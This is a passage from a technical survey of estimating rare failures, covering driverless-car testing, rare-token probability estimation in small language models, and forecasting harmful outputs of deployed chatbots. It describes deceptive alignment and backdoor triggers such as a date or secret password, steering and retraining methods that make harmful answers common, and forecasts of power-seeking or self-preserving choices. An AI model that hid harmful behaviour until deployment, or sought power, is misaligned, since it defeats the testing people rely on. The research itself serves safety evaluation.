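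A tester who uses the method of Uesato and colleagues for 1,000 runs will see about 91 failures of the first kind and has a 91% chance of seeing none of the second. In that case the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%. If one failure of the second kind occurs, it counts 1,000 times as much as each of the others, and the estimate jumps to about 12 in 10,000. The estimates average to the true value over many such tests, although almost every one of them is too low or too high.

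Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent fails in ways its weaker versions did not. They argue that their own predictors covered the failures well, since missing an important kind would have made the estimates erratic. They could check this because they also ran the driving agent 5 million times and the humanoid 20 million times at random, which gave them a reference that someone testing a real car would not have.

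The paper describes two partial safeguards. For the humanoid, the predictor raised its estimate of risk for poses unlike any in its training data. A tester can also divide the runs equally between the directed method and plain random sampling, which at most doubles the number of runs needed compared with random sampling alone. But random sampling will catch a type of failure that the directed method misses only if that type is common enough to appear in the available runs.

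An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how the problem can arise during training. In one version, the network learned only from drives that its own current strategy produced. The raw crash rate rose during training, so the network seemed to be getting better at finding failures, but its weighted estimate of the true crash rate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate strategy that did not change.

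### Simulators, roads and new software

The weights correct for the difference between the trained traffic and the simulator's natural traffic, but not for differences between the simulator and real roads. Feng and colleagues modelled road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, and left out weather and other conditions. If low sun blinds a car's cameras once in 10 million miles, a simulator without sun will never produce the resulting crashes. Even the track tests used virtual traffic, so they could not show whether the car's cameras would have detected real vehicles.

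Teoh and colleagues recall that a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and that the crash helped end Cruise's programme. Feng and colleagues simulated only vehicles, so their simulator could not have produced this crash, however long its traffic was trained. They suggest adding conditions such as weather once there is enough data on how often those conditions occur.

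Counting miles on real roads avoids this problem only while the cars keep driving in the same conditions. Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, where it has driven little, and cover cities with hardly any snow. During 2026, Waymo announced driverless operation in Denver, Tampa and other new cities, preparations for freeway testing in Dallas, and trials of a different vehicle. A low injury rate in Phoenix is an encouraging sign for driving on snowy streets in Denver, but it does not put an upper limit on the injury rate there.

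The software changes too. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller groups would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. This is reasonable for judging what the service has done so far, but a new release could introduce a fault that hundreds of millions of miles with older versions would not show.

Evidence from an earlier version is still somewhat useful if there is reason to expect the new version to behave similarly. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in the same trained traffic and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than in natural traffic. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes research that combines crash-free driving with the confidence developers had beforehand, and later work that allows for changes to the car or its use. The conclusion was that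 strong claims remain hard to prove, and that developers' confidence after safe driving depends heavily on what they could justify before it.

Waymo's fleet now drives enough to check fairly quickly whether a new software release has more serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in its areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show, with 95% confidence, that a release is no worse. The fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it covers that distance in less than a month. A release as safe as Waymo's average would pass 85% of the time. The same check for deaths, using the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, would require the software to stay unchanged for about 16 months.

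## Small language models with outputs too rare to sample

A small language model takes so little compute that, unlike a car on a test track, it can be run enough times to count its rare outputs directly. Researchers can then check an estimate of how often those outputs occur against the count. Wu and Hilton (2024) set up this comparison in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, working at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. They call the task low probability estimation.

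### Rare next tokens

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit, so the same input gives the same output and only the input is random. (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) treats the case where the input is fixed and the model samples its output at random.) They want to know the probability that a chosen target token gets the highest logit on a random input.

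They used three transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code, each with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. There were eight input distributions:

- random hexadecimal digits
- capitalised words run together, as in program code
- Python code ending in a colon
- Python code starting with "if"
- "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation
- English words
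- Spanish words
- a repeating pattern such as "A for American, R for Return"

Apart from the fixed parts of each template, the tokens are independent draws, so most inputs are gibberish. But this independence lets the tester calculate the exact probability of any input, which importance sampling requires.

To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens for each model and distribution, all with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The relative error of a measurement is about 1/√(np) for n inputs and a token of probability p. This is about 5% for a probability of 10⁻⁷ but 48% for 10⁻⁹, because a token that rare appears only about four times.

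Each method could use 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. Plain sampling is nearly useless with so few runs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would not appear at all 52% of the time, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would not appear 99.3% of the time.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the four methods are forms of importance sampling, which differ in how they look for inputs that produce the target token.

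The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the positions in the input independent but changes which tokens are likely at each position:

1. Run the model on some inputs and compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to each input token. To a first approximation, the gradient gives the amount by which putting token v at position i would raise that logit.
2. Average these amounts over the inputs to get a score sᵢ(v).
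3. Draw new inputs in which token v appears at position i with probability proportional to pᵢ(v)·exp(sᵢ(v)/T), where pᵢ(v) is its original probability.
4. Repeat, updating the scores as the inputs change.

The temperature T controls how strongly the method favors high-scoring tokens. With a large T, the inputs stay close to the original ones, and with a small T they consist almost entirely of high-scoring tokens.

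ITGIS treats the tokens' effects as additive. Suppose the target is the model's top output only when the last two tokens are identical. No token then helps by itself, so the scores cannot guide the sampling, and independent draws cannot favor matching pairs in general.

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), can favor such combinations because it scores the whole input at once. It samples inputs with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(M(x)/T), where p(x) is the original probability of input x and M(x) is the target's logit on it. MHIS can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk, like the one Driscoll and Maki took through the space of matrices. At each step it proposes replacing one token, using the gradient to choose a promising replacement, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that produces the right distribution in the long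 run. Successive inputs therefore resemble one another. The importance weights also contain an unknown constant, which the method must estimate.

Both methods divide the total weight of the successful inputs by the number of draws, so they return exactly zero if none of the inputs they try produces the target. An input that gives the target a high logit may still fail, because it may give another token an even higher one. For very rare tokens, repeated estimates can therefore be mostly zeros with an occasional overestimate, as in the driving example with two kinds of dangerous start.

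### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

The other two methods don't require finding an input that triggers the rare output. Wu and Hilton call them activation extrapolation because they run the model on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and extrapolate from those to the rare case.

Gaussian Logit Difference is the simpler of the two. For each input it records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to these shortfalls, and calculates the probability that the shortfall reaches zero. If the average shortfall is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations below the average, and the estimate is 2.9 in 10 million. This takes very little computing, but the estimate depends entirely on the tail having a normal shape. Extrapolating the growth factors of random matrices had much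 the same problem.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. By its last step, the model has condensed the input into a list of 512 numbers, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits. QLD works with these lists:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the n activations.
2. Shift and rescale them so that they average zero, vary equally in every direction and have uncorrelated coordinates. This is known as whitening.
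3. Find the shortest vector that would make the target the top token.
4. Split each activation into a part a, which lies along that vector, and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that put the target on top.

If step 1 uses the whole budget of 65,536 runs, step 5 has 4.3 billion synthetic activations, as many as the direct count used. The computer can count those that produce the target token without trying each one. The model outputs the target when the activation lies in an intersection of half-spaces, one for each rival token. So for any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, and counting them takes one lookup in a sorted list.

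Suppose the target wins only when a is among its largest one in 10,000 values and b is among a favorable one in 10,000 of its values. About six or seven of the 65,536 inputs meet each condition, but the chance that at least one input meets both is about one in 1,500. Recombination produces about 43 combinations that meet both, enough to estimate the probability of 10⁻⁸ quite well.

This is correct only if the two parts are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose that a and b are each +1 or −1 on most inputs, with random signs, but that on one input in 1,000 both are ten times as large. The random signs make them uncorrelated. If the target wins only when a exceeds the magnitude of b by 5, it never wins, because a and b always have the same magnitude. But QLD will combine a large a with an ordinary b and estimate a probability of about one in 2,000.

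### Which method won

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, which depends only on the ratio q/p and is zero when the estimate is perfect. The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they corrected each method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced every estimate x with a·xᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to give the lowest loss on the other tokens.

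On this measure importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

The correction affects that ranking by replacing zeros with a positive number b and removing any consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. Choosing its constants requires the true probabilities, which someone testing a real system would not have. The corrected scores therefore measure how well a method distinguishes rarer tokens from less rare ones. They are useful for comparing methods but give little help in deciding whether to trust a method's estimate.

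Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without the correction. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that made it reject some valid solutions in step 3. With both changes, QLD had a lower average loss than either search on all three models. Under the mildest penalty they used for the main comparison, its loss was lower by a factor of at least three. The searches did worse mainly because they returned zero for many of the rarest tokens.

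Wu and Hilton had already given a theoretical case in which searching must fail. Their model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero for any particular hash. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

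### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu added their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. Splitting methods move their population by small random steps. These aren't possible in text, where replacing one token can be a large change, but they are possible in activations, which are continuous.

The graded score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so it reaches zero when the target's logit becomes the highest. The method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs. In each round it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them to restore the total to 2,000, and moves each copy 900 small steps. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 0.7 × 10⁻⁹. Computing the score from an activation uses only the model's last step, so the moves do not require running the whole model.

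The small steps have to preserve the distribution of activations, which nobody knows exactly. Parulekar and Liu approximate it, after whitening, with independent Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. The choice of tail greatly affects the estimates on hexadecimal inputs. In a check on 12 tokens with the two-layer model, the estimate was at least a thousand times too low for one token with their chosen tail, for six with a thinner tail, and for eleven with a normal distribution. No estimate was that far off in a version where all the coordinates share one heavy tail, which suggests that treating the coordinates as independent causes part of the error.

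Splitting in activation space can reach far into the tail without running out of samples, but it samples from a fitted distribution instead of the real one. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

The method is also slow. One estimate takes three to seven times as long as with the searches and 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD, which needs about a second once the activations are available.

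### When underestimates cost more

The ranking of QLD and splitting depends on which errors the tester minds most. Parulekar and Liu use a family of losses with an adjustable parameter. At one setting, an estimate that is ten times too high costs as much as one that is ten times too low. At another, the loss is almost exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, which punishes underestimates far more. They also shift the formula slightly so that an estimate of zero gets a large penalty instead of an infinite one. Without that shift, the formulas give these penalties:

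| Size of the error | Symmetric loss, either direction | Itakura–Saito, too high | Itakura–Saito, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 times | 16.2 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

The next table gives the average losses over the eight distributions.

| Model and penalty | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, symmetric | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
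| 2 layers, symmetric | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, symmetric | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, underestimates cost more | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, underestimates cost more | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, underestimates cost more | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

Splitting scores best under the symmetric loss, though only narrowly on the two-layer model, where its poor result on hexadecimal inputs nearly cancels a clear lead on most of the others. QLD scores best under the asymmetric loss, which penalizes underestimates more, because it usually overestimates. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but is sometimes thousands of times too low, and a few such errors dominate its asymmetric score. The exact scores for the two searches are not very informative, because they depend heavily on the penalty chosen for an estimate of zero.

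QLD's errors are large. On Python inputs ending in a colon, its losses for the one-layer model were 58 and 5.3, about the same as those of a method that overestimated every probability by a factor of 500 to 1,000.

None of the methods did well in absolute terms. Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token, without looking at the models, would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, so its symmetric loss would be at most 16.2, lower than every average in the top half of the table. Always guessing 10⁻⁵ would give an asymmetric loss of at most 8.2, about the same as QLD's on the one-layer model and far lower than QLD's on the other two. The comparison is a little unfair, because choosing these guesses requires knowing the range of the answers in advance, which a tester of a new system would not know. Still, it shows that the raw estimates are not yet precise enough to compare rare tokens reliably.

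Splitting's advantage over QLD is clearest on the rarest tokens. For tokens with fewer than 20 hits in 4.3 billion samples, splitting had a symmetric loss of about 18 on every model, compared with 95 to 139 for QLD. For tokens with at least 2,000 hits (a probability above about 5 in 10 million), QLD did better on the two larger models. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain by tens of per cent, but this uncertainty is small compared with hundredfold errors.

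Parulekar and Liu conclude that a tester looking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, while one for whom false alarms are a serious problem may prefer splitting. A tester could also guard against underestimates by multiplying any method's estimates by a safety factor, though an estimate of zero would remain zero.

### Calculating the probability without any samples

The Alignment Research Center's newer method does not run the network at all. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it. (The first author is Wilson Wu. Hilton's co-author in 2024 was Gabriel Wu.)

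They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number. The function is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The weights are random and the inputs are standard normal vectors. They aim to find the average output of one particular network over all inputs.

The method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, a series of quantities that starts with the means and the covariances. Third-order cumulants measure skewness and its equivalent for groups of coordinates. A normal distribution has no cumulants beyond the second order, so the higher ones measure how far the activations are from normal. The version that tracks only means and covariances works like this:

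1. Start with means of zero, variances of one and covariances of zero, which describe the input exactly.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, again exactly.
3. Apply ReLU, treating each number as normal. Formulas give the new mean and variance of each one. For the covariance between two numbers, multiply the old covariance by the probability that the first is positive and by the probability that the second is positive.
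4. Repeat for every layer, and report the means at the end.

For example, a normal number with mean 0 and variance 1 has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34 after ReLU. If two such numbers have a covariance of 0.1 before ReLU, step 3 gives a covariance of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 afterward. The exact value is about 0.0258, so the error is around 3%.

Both approximations improve as the layers get wider. Each number entering a ReLU is a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, and sums of many weakly related terms are close to normally distributed. The covariances between different units also shrink, roughly as one over the square root of the width n, which shrinks the terms that step 3 leaves out. High dimension therefore makes this method more accurate, although it made the random tests in earlier sections misleading. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared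 error falls as 1/nᴷ.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε, and the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activations in place of ReLU, when the target error is small enough. Their experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the new method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four.

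### Rare events in random networks

To create a rare event, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is the probability that the input is above 3. The networks had three ReLU layers before the step function, and the method tracked cumulants up to the third order.

With the same amount of arithmetic as the new method, sampling could test 5,695 inputs, so it was of little use for probabilities below about 2 in 10,000. Below that level it did worse than always answering zero, because its estimate was far too high on the few occasions when it found a hit. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 2 in a million. By the formula 1/(p e²), sampling would have needed over 6 million inputs to match that error, about 1,100 times as many as it had. The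 new method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than sampling could usefully estimate.

One of the alternatives, which was close to Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference method, measured the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed a normal tail. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Slight skewness hardly affects typical values but has a large effect on the tail. With a skewness of 0.1, the standard first correction to the normal distribution changes the probability of a positive value by less than one percentage point but doubles the probability of exceeding four standard deviations, from 3.2 to 6.5 in 100,000.

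The same correction also helps explain why the method eventually fails. With a skewness of −0.1, it makes the estimated probability of exceeding four standard deviations slightly negative. That far out, the first correction is as large as the estimate it corrects, and a reliable answer needs further terms. In the experiments, once the probabilities were small enough, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

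### Why trained networks are harder

These results do not cover the models people use, because the inputs have to follow a distribution with a simple formula and the networks have to be wide and shallow. Errors build up from layer to layer, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the depth at a fixed width would make the error eight times as large. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

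Comparing arithmetic operations also makes the method look somewhat faster than it is. The Alignment Research Center's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, acknowledges that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it yet.

The restriction to random weights is the most serious. The method assumes that departures from the normal distribution are small and that the lowest-order departures matter most. Training can strengthen particular high-order departures, for example by building a unit that responds only when five features occur together. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising the calculated loss instead of a sampled one. The network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the weights became less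 random.

For trained networks, the team proposes giving the method extra information about which high-order terms to track and updating that information at every training step. It expects this to be much harder than the random case. Meanwhile, the Alignment Research Center has started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

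Researchers make this effort because they worry that searches will miss rare failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that current methods for reducing catastrophic behavior depend on finding an input that causes it, then training the system until that input no longer does. If such inputs are rare enough, the people searching will find none and won't be able to tell a safe system from one whose failures they missed.

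The team is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system with harmful aims behaves well during training so that people will deploy it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on today's inputs would find nothing wrong, but a method that examines the model's internals might find the mechanism that responds to the date.

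The 2024 essay gives a simple example of how such an estimate could work. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding a catastrophic input. But if the 20 features always occur together, the probability is one in 100. Assuming independence could therefore make this estimate far too low, although it made QLD's estimates too high.

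In 2024 the team had not yet beaten importance sampling with methods of this kind. *Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. Random networks were the natural place to start, because they are the simplest and every trained network begins as one. The team conjectures that reasoning from a network's weights can always match sampling if one also knows how training produced the weights. Wu and colleagues call this conjecture bold. It would imply, for instance, that researchers could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

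If good estimates of rare-output probabilities existed for trained networks, developers could train the networks to lower them. Ordinary training uses only sampled inputs, so it may never encounter a rare disaster. Training against an estimate that includes the disaster's probability could reduce that probability even if the disaster had never occurred. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the plan as training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

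The argument that searches can miss failures is sound, and the SHA-256 example shows that an estimate can sometimes succeed where no search could. The full plan is much more speculative. It needs a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and according to the 2024 essay, nobody yet knows how to build one with the required properties. It also needs the right input distribution, because a very small probability of failure under the wrong one offers little protection. If a model misbehaves only on inputs containing a secret password of 256 random bits, the probability of failure on random inputs is about 10⁻⁷⁷, but anyone who knows the password can cause the failure every time. The team argues that a deceptive system would sometimes mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophe on test inputs would be higher than a safe system's. The estimates would then only have to reveal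 that difference, even if neither was accurate.

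## Deployed language models: forecasting failures from small evaluations

Evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Wu and Hilton could check their estimates for small models against 4.3 billion runs, but such a check is infeasible for a large model before its release.

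Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, argue that near-perfect benchmark scores hide differences that matter at this scale. As in Kaur's AdvBench example, a few hundred questions cannot reliably distinguish a model that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99.999% of the time. At a billion queries a day, the first would make a million errors and the second 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that a model is right at least 99.999% of the time takes about 300,000 trials without an error.

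### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A chatbot normally chooses each word at random, using probabilities that it calculates, so the same question can get different answers. A failure rate of one in 10,000 could therefore mean that one question in 10,000 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, or that every question gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average. Asking each of many questions once gives the same failure rate in both cases. Asking a single randomly chosen question 10,000 times would almost never produce a harmful answer in the first case, but would produce at least one 63% of the time in the second.

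Most safety tests vary the question and sample only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly harmful requests from five openly available models. The requests used no tricks to get round the models' safety training. They compared these answers with the single answer each model gives to a request when it always picks the most likely next word.

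| Model | Harmful requests answered, one attempt | Answered at least once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column probably overstates the danger somewhat, because another language model judged which answers were harmful. Even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests if the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000. The results for Phi-4 and Olmo show that the judge's error rate on their answers was lower than that, but a count of requests with at least one flagged answer is still very sensitive to such mistakes. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

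### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast failures from what they call the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. One sampled answer is either safe or not, but the elicitation probability can distinguish a query that nearly works from one that never will, even if every sampled answer to both was safe. The forecast takes four steps:

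1. Draw m evaluation queries from the distribution expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of evaluation queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the worst query among n.

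The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws, once rescaled, follows one of three standard shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls exponentially and so looks straight on a logarithmic plot. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect this shape. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a kind of optimisation, so they expect it to follow a law similar to the one for training language models, in which the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing used increases.

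If the line is right, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose a tester has 1,000 evaluation queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a billion, and one in 1,000 has at least one in a million. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds, so the next values are 4 for one query in 10,000, 2.67 for one in 100,000 and 1.78 for one in a million.

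| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | evaluation |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | evaluation |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 billion | 30% | forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 evaluation queries once would almost certainly produce no failure. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the forecast probabilities add up to about a 0.6% chance of at least one failure, and the worst query accounts for about a third of that.

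The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the one-in-1,000 value had been one in 3 million instead of one in a million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from one in 460 to about one in 2,300.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. They measured the chance that each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models) would reply with one particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this chance exactly, as the product of the probabilities of the sentence's words.

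Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of evaluation and deployment size tested for the worst query, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most queries are far from the tail and provide little information about its shape.

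Over all those settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. For a developer, a forecast that is too low by that much is much worse than one that is too high.

The exact-sentence measure also ignores every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. Their average error was a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it is also easier, because sampling a few hundred answers can only measure fairly common behavior,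 which leaves less room for an error of several powers of ten.

Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. They forecast how likely the worst prompt would be to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions. On questions where no evaluation prompt had raised the probability of the bad choice above 50%, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model would do in open-ended use.

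### What a straight line can miss

These forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation contained. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, which Jones and colleagues regard as only slightly more extrapolation because the axis is logarithmic. But the line may not stay straight that far. The tail of the growth factors of random matrices also looked straight over the range that could be sampled, and it was not straight beyond that range.

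*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses the forecast's errors mathematically and finds that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it when the evaluation misses a rare group of queries with a high failure rate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) includes this effect as a separate term in the forecast error.

Suppose that one query in 20,000 is in a language for which safety training did not work, and that the model gives a harmful answer to half of these queries. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no queries in that language. The ten highest scores will then all come from ordinary queries, and the line may give a worst case of one in 460 for 100,000 queries, as in the example above. But a deployment of that size will contain about five queries in that language, so the true worst case is one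 in two. This mistake could not be detected from the evaluation data, even if the line fitted them well.

The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a new model and users may find new uses for it.

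Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase. The paraphrases were not designed as attacks, so users could easily write similar ones by chance. A benchmark with one wording per request would miss much of this variation.

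Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among paraphrases they had held out, and they report close agreement. This test is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both.

### Making a rare answer common

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed if the tester can find a second model that often gives harmful answers, and whose harmful answers are roughly the same as those the original would give.

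Angell and colleagues make the second model by steering the first. They record the first model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and take the difference between the two averages. They then add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.

The importance weight of each harmful answer is a product of probability ratios, one for every word, so it can become very large. To limit it, the tester can mix the steered model's word probabilities with the original model's, and can switch back to the original model after the first few words. If the two models are mixed equally, each word contributes a factor of at most 2, so switching back after ten words limits the weight of any answer to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The tester chooses the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by searching for the combination that should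 give the steadiest estimates.

The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, probabilities of about one in 10,000 were estimated from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers. The direct counts used for comparison had only 10,000 samples per request, so a measured rate of one in 10,000 is based on a single harmful answer. The paper also lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too low to check by direct sampling.

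*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes a method that retrains the model instead of steering it. The method needs only a signal that tends to rise as the failure gets closer, not examples of the failure. For an agent that might delete important data, the signal could be the probability it assigns to a delete command at each step. Training raises this signal, while a penalty limits how far the model's word probabilities move from the original ones. The penalty adjusts automatically, growing if a few samples start to carry most of the total weight.

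The tests used 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short text. Researchers can calculate the probability of such an event accurately without seeing it happen, by adding up the chance that the word comes next at each step where it has not yet appeared. This gave reliable reference probabilities down to one in a billion.

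For 60 events on GPT-2 with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method used only 128 samples after training, and 95% of its estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. Training took 38,400 samples per event, so the method is worthwhile only for very rare events. For three words appearing in a set order with a probability of one in 10,000, plain sampling was more than twice as efficient once training was included. At one in 800,000, the trained method was 35 times more efficient.

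A word's appearance is a convenient substitute for a real failure, but it is much easier to define and steer towards. If the signal favors only some of the ways a failure can occur, the estimate can be too low while looking accurate, as with the half-space system that also failed on its other side.

### Reversing the safety training

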